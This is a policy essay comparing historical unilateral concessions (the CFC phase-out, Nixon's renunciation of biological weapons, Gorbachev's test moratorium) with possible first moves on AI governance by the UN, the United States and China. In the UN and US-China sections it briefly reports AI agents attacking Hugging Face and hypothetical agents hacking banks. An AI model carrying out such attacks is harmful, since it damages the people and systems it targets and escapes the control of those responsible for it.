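Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to protect the layer but set no limits on the gases. They added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol, which originally required a freeze at 1986 levels, a cut of 20 per cent by mid-1994 and another 30 per cent by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

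DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had led the industry's opposition to further controls, but in 1986, between the two agreements, it began lobbying for a binding international agreement. DuPont said it had resisted earlier because any ozone loss would be gradual, so regulators had time to wait for the science.

DuPont had a quarter of the world CFC market and a lot to lose from a ban, but it could also sell substitutes. It had patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980, and it applied for more than twenty further patents on alternatives just before and after the Montreal Protocol. In 1988, the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke of the prospect of "a billion-pound market", according to Dialogue Earth.

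Greenpeace's critical case study, *Du Pont*, shows how limited the change was. In 1987 the company told the US Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". That position is consistent with its support for a treaty, because American rules alone would have handicapped DuPont against foreign competitors, while a treaty would bind them too. In terms of the threshold model, DuPont's condition for joining was that the rules also cover its rivals.

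On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer over the Northern Hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7 to 3 per cent. DuPont then announced, three weeks after its refusal, that it would stop production as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," an environmental lawyer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In April, makers of foam food containers said they would stop using CFCs too.

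The Montreal Protocol has lasted better than any of the arms control measures. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits it with halting 99 per cent of world production of these chemicals. DuPont deserves only part of the credit, because governments had signed a convention before it acted, and its final decision followed evidence of damage to the ozone layer.

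### Nixon and biological weapons, 1969

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, limited research to defense, and told the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were slow and unreliable, and that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little use for them in retaliation. The United States kept its chemical weapons, but giving up biological weapons relieved some of the criticism it faced for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

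Nixon does not appear to have consulted Moscow before renouncing biological weapons in 1969. His government then publicised the destruction of its stocks, which began in 1971, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might accept a separate ban on biological weapons. A year later, the two powers submitted identical draft treaties, much weaker than an earlier British text. In 1972, about two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, states signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which had no system of verification.

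The Soviet Union became one of the convention's three official custodians and then secretly broke it, as David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand*. Its government had decided between 1969 and 1971 to start a new programme to genetically engineer novel bacteria and viruses for military use, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union*. Soviet leaders were therefore planning to expand their arsenal while their diplomats moved towards a ban.

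More openness from Washington might not have changed this. Sergei Rogov, a Russian specialist on the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they gave. Both countries had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). Nixon's decision ended the American programme and led to a treaty that still exists, but it left the Soviet programme free to grow.

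### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

In June 1985, Gorbachev proposed in a private letter to President Ronald Reagan that both countries stop nuclear tests. On 28 July he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop on 6 August, and he announced this publicly on 29 July. He renewed the moratorium several times and kept it until the United States tested again in February 1987.

Of the first movers in these cases, the Soviet Union held out longest without the other side following suit. According to a Soviet Central Committee paper of December 1986, published by the Wilson Center (1986), the United States carried out 23 nuclear tests during the Soviet testing halt. The Los Angeles Times (1986) put the number at 24. Yet the Reagan administration thought the Soviet Union had sacrificed little by halting its tests. Some officials believed that it had rushed through an unusual number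 just beforehand, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests".

Reagan offered to let Soviet experts measure a test in Nevada instead. His government was building new nuclear weapons and wanted tests for its research on missile defence. It also remembered an earlier moratorium. In March 1958, the Soviet Union had said it would stop testing if others did, and the United States had joined that autumn. The halt lasted nearly three years before the Soviet Union ended it with some 40 explosions in a few weeks, as the US government complained in a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985).

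Gorbachev made matters worse by announcing his decision publicly just one day after the private letter. Jack Matlock, later US ambassador in Moscow, took this as a sign that the Soviets did not expect an agreement.

The moratorium did not lead to a joint halt, but it revived discussion of testing. Experts from the two countries held six meetings on testing in 1986 and 1987, and in 1988 each side visited the other's test site. Two older treaties limiting the size of explosions came into force in 1990. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped make these steps possible, although relations were also improving for other reasons. Gorbachev's second moratorium, announced in October 1991, achieved more. It prompted a bill in the US Congress to halt American tests. The bill became law a year later, and the United States has not resumed testing.

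### How often do rivals reciprocate?

Lists of historic first moves tend to favour the ones that worked, because ignored offers leave much less of a record than offers that led to treaties. Suppose governments made twenty offers and their rivals matched five. If historians remember all five successes but only three of the fifteen failures, their list will show a success rate of 63 per cent instead of the true 25 per cent.

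Even a complete list of first moves would mislead, because leaders choose when to make them. Kennedy already knew when he spoke that Khrushchev would receive his negotiators. The same speech in a worse year might have achieved nothing, as the rejected offer of 1961 suggests. Bidgood and Revill, who studied the cases of 1969, 1985 and 1991, warn that three American and Soviet examples are too few to support general conclusions.

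The nuclear test moratoria are a slightly fairer sample, because the rivals and the subject stayed the same. The other side matched the moratoria of 1958, 1963 and 1991 but refused to match the one in 1985. The 1958 moratorium collapsed, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

More recent moves have had modest results. In 2019, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. It failed, mostly because others did not reciprocate. In 2022, the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites. The UN General Assembly supported the idea in a resolution that year, and 54 companies have endorsed it, but it is still not binding.

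In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman avoided the problem of hand-picked examples by studying relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They found that the three did answer cooperation with cooperation, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". But bureaucratic routine also shaped what each government did, and the links between the three pairs of countries were uneven. A single gesture can easily be overlooked amid that routine, so whoever moves first has good reason to repeat it.

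This is the best evidence that first moves can work between rivals, and it is a good reason to doubt that great powers just accept concessions and give nothing in return. It is weaker evidence about large, one-off sacrifices, because most dealings between governments are much smaller.

### Which conditions recur, and do they hold for AI?

| Case | Private talks beforehand | Easy to detect a breach | Substitute for what was given up | Domestic support |
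|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Months of letters | Yes | Underground tests | Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 |
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | A briefing and a call on the day | No | Precise conventional weapons | Strong in Washington, mixed in Moscow |
| CFCs, 1985–88 | Formal negotiations | Easier than for weapons, since firms sold CFCs openly | New refrigerants and solvents | Growing alarm about ozone loss |
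| Biological weapons, 1969 | Apparently none with Moscow | No | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Strong pressure to act |
| Test moratorium, 1985 | Letters, the last a day before the announcement | Disputed for underground tests | None for the tests Washington wanted | Weak in Washington |

A substitute was available in all three successes. The United States had none in 1985, when it would have had to give up tests it wanted for new weapons. Nixon did have substitutes, but they did not restrain the Soviet programme. A substitute makes it easier for an actor to give something up, and the rival needs one as much as the actor that moves first.

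The size of the first mover's sacrifice explains little about whether the other side responded. Kennedy, Bush and Nixon drew responses by giving up things they could spare, while Gorbachev's long moratorium went unanswered. This fits poorly with the theory of costly signals. Bidgood and Revill still recommend steps that require a real sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and they may be right for rivals who deeply distrust each other. But by the summer of 1963 and the autumn of 1991, the other side already wanted something similar, so the first mover had less need to prove its sincerity.

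The 1985 and 1991 cases also suggest that unilateral steps work better when weapons development has levelled off. Both superpowers had largely finished modernising their arsenals by 1991, whereas in 1985 only the Soviet Union was near that point. This is discouraging for AI, because frontier models are still improving fast. A developer or government competing to improve them resembles Reagan's administration in 1985 more than Bush's in 1991.

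The other conditions are partly met. American and Chinese officials talked before the September announcement of their incident channel, so private preparation is possible. Domestic support is divided. Some chief executives have asked for slower development, but the US government rejects international supervision.

A company that promises to test its models or report accidents can keep selling those models. A company that promises not to build a more capable model has no substitute comparable to DuPont's new refrigerants, unless it can earn enough from the models it already has. If a rule covered only released models, companies could also keep more dangerous ones for internal use, much as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground after the 1963 test ban.

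### Can others see what an AI developer is doing?

The most serious objection to the nuclear analogy is that software is harder to observe than an explosion. A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive material across borders, where other countries can detect it without anyone's permission. A data centre training a forbidden model may look, from outside, just like one serving customers. Developers can also copy a model to another site or change it after an inspector has tested it. On this view, a first move in AI can't reassure a rival, because the rival can't tell whether the promise has been kept.

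The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban couldn't agree on how to detect underground tests, so they banned the tests they could detect. AI negotiators face a similar difficulty, and they could also start with conduct that people outside the company can detect. For instance, if a developer promises to report attacks by its own AI agents, victims can expose some of the attacks it leaves out by going public themselves, as Australia did in September.

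A government or company that acts first can also let outsiders inspect what it does. The United States let Soviet experts into its nuclear test site in Nevada in 1988, and an AI company can host an embedded evaluator without waiting for a treaty. Inspection gives outsiders better evidence than a promise does, although an evaluator can only check the models and computers that the company reveals.

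The reply works for incident reports and tests of known models, but it is much weaker for a limit on secret development, where biological weapons are a closer precedent than nuclear tests. Research on treating a disease can resemble research on spreading it, and the Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme while it was a custodian of the treaty banning such weapons. A government would need some way to look for undeclared AI projects before it gave up a decisive lead in return for another government's promise.

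## First moves open to the United Nations

The United Nations builds no frontier models, so it has no technical lead it could give up to reassure a rival. But its officials and member states can gather evidence that changes how governments see the danger, and they can present a single text to all governments before competing texts multiply. Starting this work takes little agreement, but it becomes difficult later, when a government has to accept a duty it dislikes.

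### What each UN body can start by itself

The Secretary-General can call a meeting if he finds a host. In mid-September 2026, a reporter asked Guterres whether the General Assembly's high-level week would be the perfect moment for a summit on AI. He answered that there was no time to prepare one properly, but that a serious summit made sense "at the right moment", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. About ten weeks later, he and Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, hosted one in Bridgetown without needing a vote by governments.

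Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and none has a veto. A majority can therefore create a body, commission a study or open negotiations even if the United States or China objects. The Assembly cannot make either country take part, and its resolutions do not bind them.

In the Security Council, a single veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France stops a decision. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so none of the five can use it to keep a subject off the agenda. Each of the fifteen members serves as president for a month in turn and can use that month to hold a meeting on AI, as France did in September. A few members can also make a statement together without a vote. On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term, Slovenia issued a statement on AI and international security supported by France, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's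 *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

### The Scientific Panel

The Assembly's main step on AI so far is resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel as the first global scientific body on AI. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so no government forced a vote.

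The Secretary-General proposes the Panel's forty experts, and the Assembly appoints them. They must publish an annual report that synthesises existing research on AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, and they can issue shorter thematic briefs in between. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a similar but older body, takes six or seven years over each assessment, as Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. On that timetable, an assessment begun at the time of the Bletchley Park summit would appear in about 2030. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. The AI Panel works much faster, but it has less time for review, and its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

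The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. It found that AI was advancing rapidly, especially in reasoning, coding and science. It identified risks including misinformation, privacy violations, cyberattacks and a "superintelligence" that could become difficult to control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). A more comprehensive report should follow in 2027.

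The Panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, just before the Assembly's general debate in September, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. This was about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A later brief urged countries to test models in their own languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean Creoles, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

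The argument for the Panel is that shared evidence makes agreement easier. American officials are unlikely to accept a warning about careless development from Beijing, or Chinese officials from Washington, but both might accept it from a body that neither controls. The ozone case offers some support, since DuPont gave up CFCs soon after a scientific panel reported damage over the Northern Hemisphere.

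Oweke cites climate change and biodiversity as fields where such bodies have helped bring about collective action. Climate is a mixed example, because the IPCC has published assessments since 1990 and global emissions still rose for most of that time. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but most countries in 1990 had no cheap replacement for coal and oil. Governments probably respond most to evidence when they can afford to act on it.

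Governments disagreed about the Panel's independence during the negotiations. Developing countries wanted governments to guide its administration and have more say in nominating the experts. Richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence the findings. This account comes from Oweke, who took part in the argument as the representative of a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Governments could not settle such questions, so they adopted a vague resolution that left out how the Panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, all member states meet to decide its rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest.

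Governments found it easier to agree that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. But four of its forty members work mainly for such companies in the United States, and Oweke doubts that the Panel can escape the companies' influence. Excluding these four would also have a drawback, because few people outside the companies know how frontier models behave before release.

Access to data may turn out to be the harder problem. The Panel synthesises existing research, so it depends on what companies and outside scientists have published. A few companies hold much of the most important evidence, such as failed safety tests and near misses during training. The Panel can describe the Hugging Face attack because the victim and several investigators made it public, but it has no comparable way to learn about an attack that a developer noticed and kept secret.

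### The first Global Dialogue

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that it drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in discussions on AI governance. GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend to produce a treaty. Delegates discussed broad themes, including access to AI, the skills and computing power that poorer countries lack, and safe and trustworthy systems.

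In a summary published in September, the co-chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These differences leave open most of what a negotiator would need to know. The summary is also the co-chairs' own account of the meeting, so no government has to endorse its wording.

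The participants' national statements differed widely. Three legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay asked for AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars also found very little about which forum should deal with AI as a danger to peace and security. Only universal access to the technology and the ability to govern it came up often enough that they thought commitments could follow.

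The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is more demanding. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will inform a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Panel has to present its findings at every Dialogue, and Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation thinks the co-chairs should use its work to structure the consultations from the start.

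If governments agreed on common understandings, these would be closer to shared principles than anything in the first summary. The risk is that they will agree only on capacity-building, the easiest subject. A page on that would satisfy most of the delegations that spoke in Geneva, but it would require nothing of the companies that build frontier models.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

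France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Council's meeting on frontier AI. The Council heard from Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel. Amodei made the most specific requests, asking for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international mechanisms for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

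Bengio was less sympathetic to the companies. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported him as saying that they had chosen to race and that governments should not accept their claim to be trapped. The models discussed earlier suggest that he was partly right, since a developer can always choose restraint but may lose heavily if it does so alone.

Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said development and security deserved equal weight.

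The day before, US President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Kratsios, his science adviser, then told the Council to concentrate on sharing best practices that build domestic capacity. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This is a reasonable objection to detailed global rules in 2026, but it is also a good argument for paying scientists to study the technology, which is the Panel's job.

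American and Chinese officials were already discussing a notification system before the Council met, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Council therefore may not deserve credit for the incident channel that the White House announced two days after the meeting. Earlier Council meetings on AI had not led the two governments to agree on regulation. At the first meeting on AI's risks, in 2023, China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and in 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, chaired another. American support for using the Council in this way ended after a change of administration.

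The September meeting was still useful to anyone preparing a proposal, because it put Amodei's four requests and the main governments' reactions on the public record in a single afternoon. Kratsios explicitly rejected a global regulatory scheme, but neither he nor Fu ruled out exchanging information about incidents.

### What Guterres asked for in Bridgetown

Before the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Gill told Goldberg that he hoped for a clearer picture of the practical elements of a common approach to AI risk. Neither the UN nor Barbados planned to negotiate rules there. A common approach would let countries keep their own laws rather than adopt uniform global regulation. They could still use the same terms, run comparable tests and learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses.

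Press reports conflict on what Guterres then requested because he made the request twice, in different words. In his address, he called on member states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel. At the close, he told reporters that "we are issuing a call from Bridgetown" for states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, dpa-AFX reported.

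States would comply with the second wording as soon as they held a first meeting, while the first wording requires a text by 23 November 2027, although "develop" still falls short of "adopt". He presented the weaker second wording as the summit's joint call, perhaps because his partners would support no more, or perhaps because he was speaking loosely. A government that wants to take up the call should say which version it is answering.

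According to UA.News, the framework would contain common safety measures, coordinated testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of frontier models. Most of these fit Gill's modest description, but independent oversight goes further because someone would need the right to examine what an American or Chinese company has built. The United States will probably resist that part first.

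Mottley argued on behalf of small states. Asked what should happen if an AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, she said the laboratory behind the model should be held responsible. She also agreed that a government should be able to cut off access to a model urgently. Barbados could order this within its own territory, but it would need help from an American or Chinese authority to hold the laboratory responsible.

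Guterres had already called for work on the framework in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. Repeating the request helps to keep attention on it, but he addressed it to all member states and asked none of them to go first, so each government can wait for the others without appearing to refuse. In Bridgetown, he did not name a negotiating forum either. Gill mentioned several meetings in 2027 where governments could take the framework further.

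| Date (2027) | Occasion | Use for the Bridgetown call |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 May | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Governments consult on common understandings |
| June | AI summit in Switzerland | A smaller group could present a draft |
| September | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Governments could endorse what they agreed in May |
| 23 November | One year after Bridgetown | A framework is due, on the stronger wording |
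| December | G20 summit, Manchester | Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency |

### Four possible next steps

A common format for reporting serious AI incidents would probably meet the least opposition. Amodei asked the Council for reporting mechanisms, and Gill wants countries to share information about incidents and near misses. Fu asked for emergency response and cross-border cooperation, which suggests support for shared reporting too. The United States has accepted an incident channel with China, though it may prefer to keep incident warnings between the two governments.

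The format could start as a single page recording which system acted, what it did, whom it affected and whether anyone had contained it. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue could circulate a draft before May, and willing states and companies could use it without waiting for the rest. It would then serve as the kind of focal point described earlier. Confidentiality is likely to cause arguments, because a company that reports an incident may invite lawsuits and governments will want to leave out military and intelligence systems.

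A capacity-building fund would appeal most to developing countries. Guterres has proposed one so that they can build infrastructure and test AI systems in local conditions. The fund would also ease their suspicion that talk of safety is a way to restrict access. Marivate's point about languages shows how safety and access can go together, since a government that can test a model in its own language is better able to use it and to object to it.

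The idea fits Kratsios's advice to build domestic capacity, but his government has been cutting its UN funding and seems an unlikely donor. Other rich countries, or companies that want new markets, would have to pay. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in Bridgetown that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. A fund that only bought computing power from such companies would do little for safety, so donors should set aside part of the money for testing.

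The Assembly could also request, by majority vote, a study of a new international institution, which the signatories of the Call for Control want. The study could build on the work of a UN advisory body, which had recommended a small AI office and an exchange for technical standards by September 2024, according to the United Nations. The United States would oppose an institution with regulatory powers, and some UN agencies might resist as well. Oweke describes the agencies as competing for mandates and lobbying governments to strengthen their own at the expense of others. Reluctant governments could also use a study as an excuse to delay, so the resolution should set a date on which the Assembly will decide what to do with the findings.

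The most ambitious step is an Assembly resolution with a negotiating mandate, an instruction to begin talks on a text by a given date. France and Guterres have asked for an international framework, and Bengio urged the Council to support binding frameworks. China's general statements leave it free to support or oppose a specific mandate. The Assembly could outvote the United States, but the talks might then produce rules without the government whose companies lead the field. Developing countries would want guarantees of access before they agreed to safety duties, and their votes would decide whether the resolution passed.

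### How UN talks stall: the case of autonomous weapons

Governments agree on much of the substance in the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can still block a decision.

Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. In March, the chair of the expert group on the subject thought they would miss the deadline, according to ThePrint. But on 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus, and its members agreed on elements of a possible instrument. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), they left open whether that instrument would be legally binding. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's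 disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

The decision then moved to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Russia's procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). On the last night, delegates argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning.

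States agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument and to have the expert group recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate requires states to elaborate the text "by consensus", so the objection that blocked a stronger decision this year can also block the next one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the way to a binding instrument remained open, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, said states had missed an opportunity.

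Accounts differ on who resisted. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules soon. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a Guardian report, puts most of the blame on Russia and says that American delegates looked for a compromise. It describes China and many European states as open to a new protocol, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that develop such weapons and preferred a non-binding agreement. If that is right, France wanted an international framework for frontier AI in September and avoided binding rules on autonomous weapons in November. A government's general support for AI rules is poor evidence of how it will vote on rules for something it makes.

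The decision rule mattered more than the number of supporters. In October, the demand won 163 votes in the Assembly's committee, far more than it needed. A month later in Geneva, where decisions require consensus, a handful of states blocked the same demand. In the threshold model, a consensus rule means that nothing happens until even the most reluctant government joins. The convention's members last banned a type of weapon in 1995, when they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers.

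Supporters of consensus reasonably answer that rules Russia and the United States have accepted will restrain more weapons than rules they ignore. Governments went outside the convention to ban cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the ban. But the treaty set a standard for the countries that accepted it, and they did not have to wait for Russia to agree.

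Drafters of an AI resolution will face the same choice, and should agree on how the text will be adopted before they argue about its substance. One option is to seek consensus until a fixed date and allow a vote after that. Reluctant powers would then have a reason to bargain, because they could no longer block the text just by delaying. They could still refuse to join, so this arrangement suits incident reporting better than limits on AI capability. Incident reports are useful even if some states stay out, while capability limits would achieve little without the United States and China.

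The missed deadline also suggests that the Bridgetown call could go unmet. Guterres set a date for the weapons instrument, and states let it pass without consequence. He has now asked for an AI framework within a year on similar terms.

### A possible vacancy in January

Guterres is due to leave office before he can press for the framework, and in early December the Security Council had still not agreed on a successor. The Council must recommend a candidate to the General Assembly with at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, with eleven votes in favour and four against, but two of those against were permanent members, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*.

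The UN Charter has no procedure for a Secretary-General's term that ends without a successor. Governments might extend Guterres's term or appoint an acting head, according to Fakti's *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres* (2026). A former UN official warned that a vacancy would restrict important appointments and the adoption of the budget. Guterres has said he will advise his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI, but a new Secretary-General will also inherit several wars and a shortage of money.

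A vacancy would most hurt plans that depend on the Secretary-General's office, such as a new fund or a study of a new institution. The Scientific Panel and the co-chairs of the second Dialogue can continue working because they already have mandates from the Assembly. A government that wants the UN to act in early 2027 should therefore take its draft to the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis well before May.

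## First moves open to the United States and China

The United States and China can act on AI without a new Secretary-General or anyone's vote. Their leaders have reached several small agreements since 2024, most of them a sentence or two long. The easiest first moves would be to turn these agreements into working arrangements. The incident channel is the obvious place to start, because the September announcement left out almost everything an official would need to know to use it.

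### From Lima to Shenzhen

When President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the US account archived by The American Presidency Project, and agreed that militaries should develop AI prudently. The nuclear commitment was easy to make, since neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to launch his missiles. It did not cover attack-warning software, which could still mislead the person deciding whether to launch.

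The Trump administration held no official AI dialogue with China before September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Trump and Xi had agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start one, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. An offer to talk requires little commitment, so a rival can attribute it to fear as easily as to goodwill.

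Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York just before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI, and Bessent said he had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

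On the morning of his 24 September summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day the White House announced the dialogue and the channel. Anyone preparing a proposal for either government should therefore give more weight to what its negotiators have already accepted on narrow subjects than to its public speeches.

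### The two September texts, line by line

The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its lines on AI, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints much of the rest. Xinhua published the Chinese government's eight-point list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same title.

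| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
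| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Both agree to establish one for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such point |
| Arms control | Trump advocated talks among the United States, Russia and China | No such point |

The two texts match closely on the channel, but in both the governments promise only to set it up. A government could install the equipment, never send a warning and still keep that promise. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for or what each side would tell the other. Arab48 noted that the White House also didn't name the agencies that would run the channel.

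The disagreement over the name could later lead to a disagreement over which incidents the channel covers. If American officials decided that "super intelligence" meant only the most advanced models, they would not count an accident involving an ordinary AI agent, but China would. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a list of example incidents, without settling what to call the technology.

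The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A military working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls this the group's fourth meeting, while UA.News, summarising a South China Morning Post report, calls it the first. It may have been only the first since the September summit. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

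### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times had suggested that the "next exchange" in the White House text referred to this meeting, and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. If a conversation between the leaders counts as that exchange, it took place on time.

The outcome is harder to establish. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The US government had not published its own account when that article appeared. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, also reported that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Neither newspaper mentioned a separate session of AI officials, an exchange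 of testing methods or an opening date for the channel.

Expectations for Shenzhen had been low. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several American experts said that a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would count as a success. It is still unknown whether Shenzhen met that standard, because officials could have exchanged such information privately.

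The most specific result, the understanding on military decisions, depends on Bessent's account. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to The Straits Times, Bessent also described it in different ways on CNBC. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

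The first of these versions seems to forbid a warship's software from firing automatically at an incoming missile unless a person takes part, while the other two probably allow it. Until the governments agree on a text, each can choose the version that suits its own weapons.

### What the hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement did

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum specifying the cable route, a backup radio circuit, the equipment and the languages. They chose writing partly because translators could handle a written message more reliably than a tense conversation. Operators sent test messages every hour.

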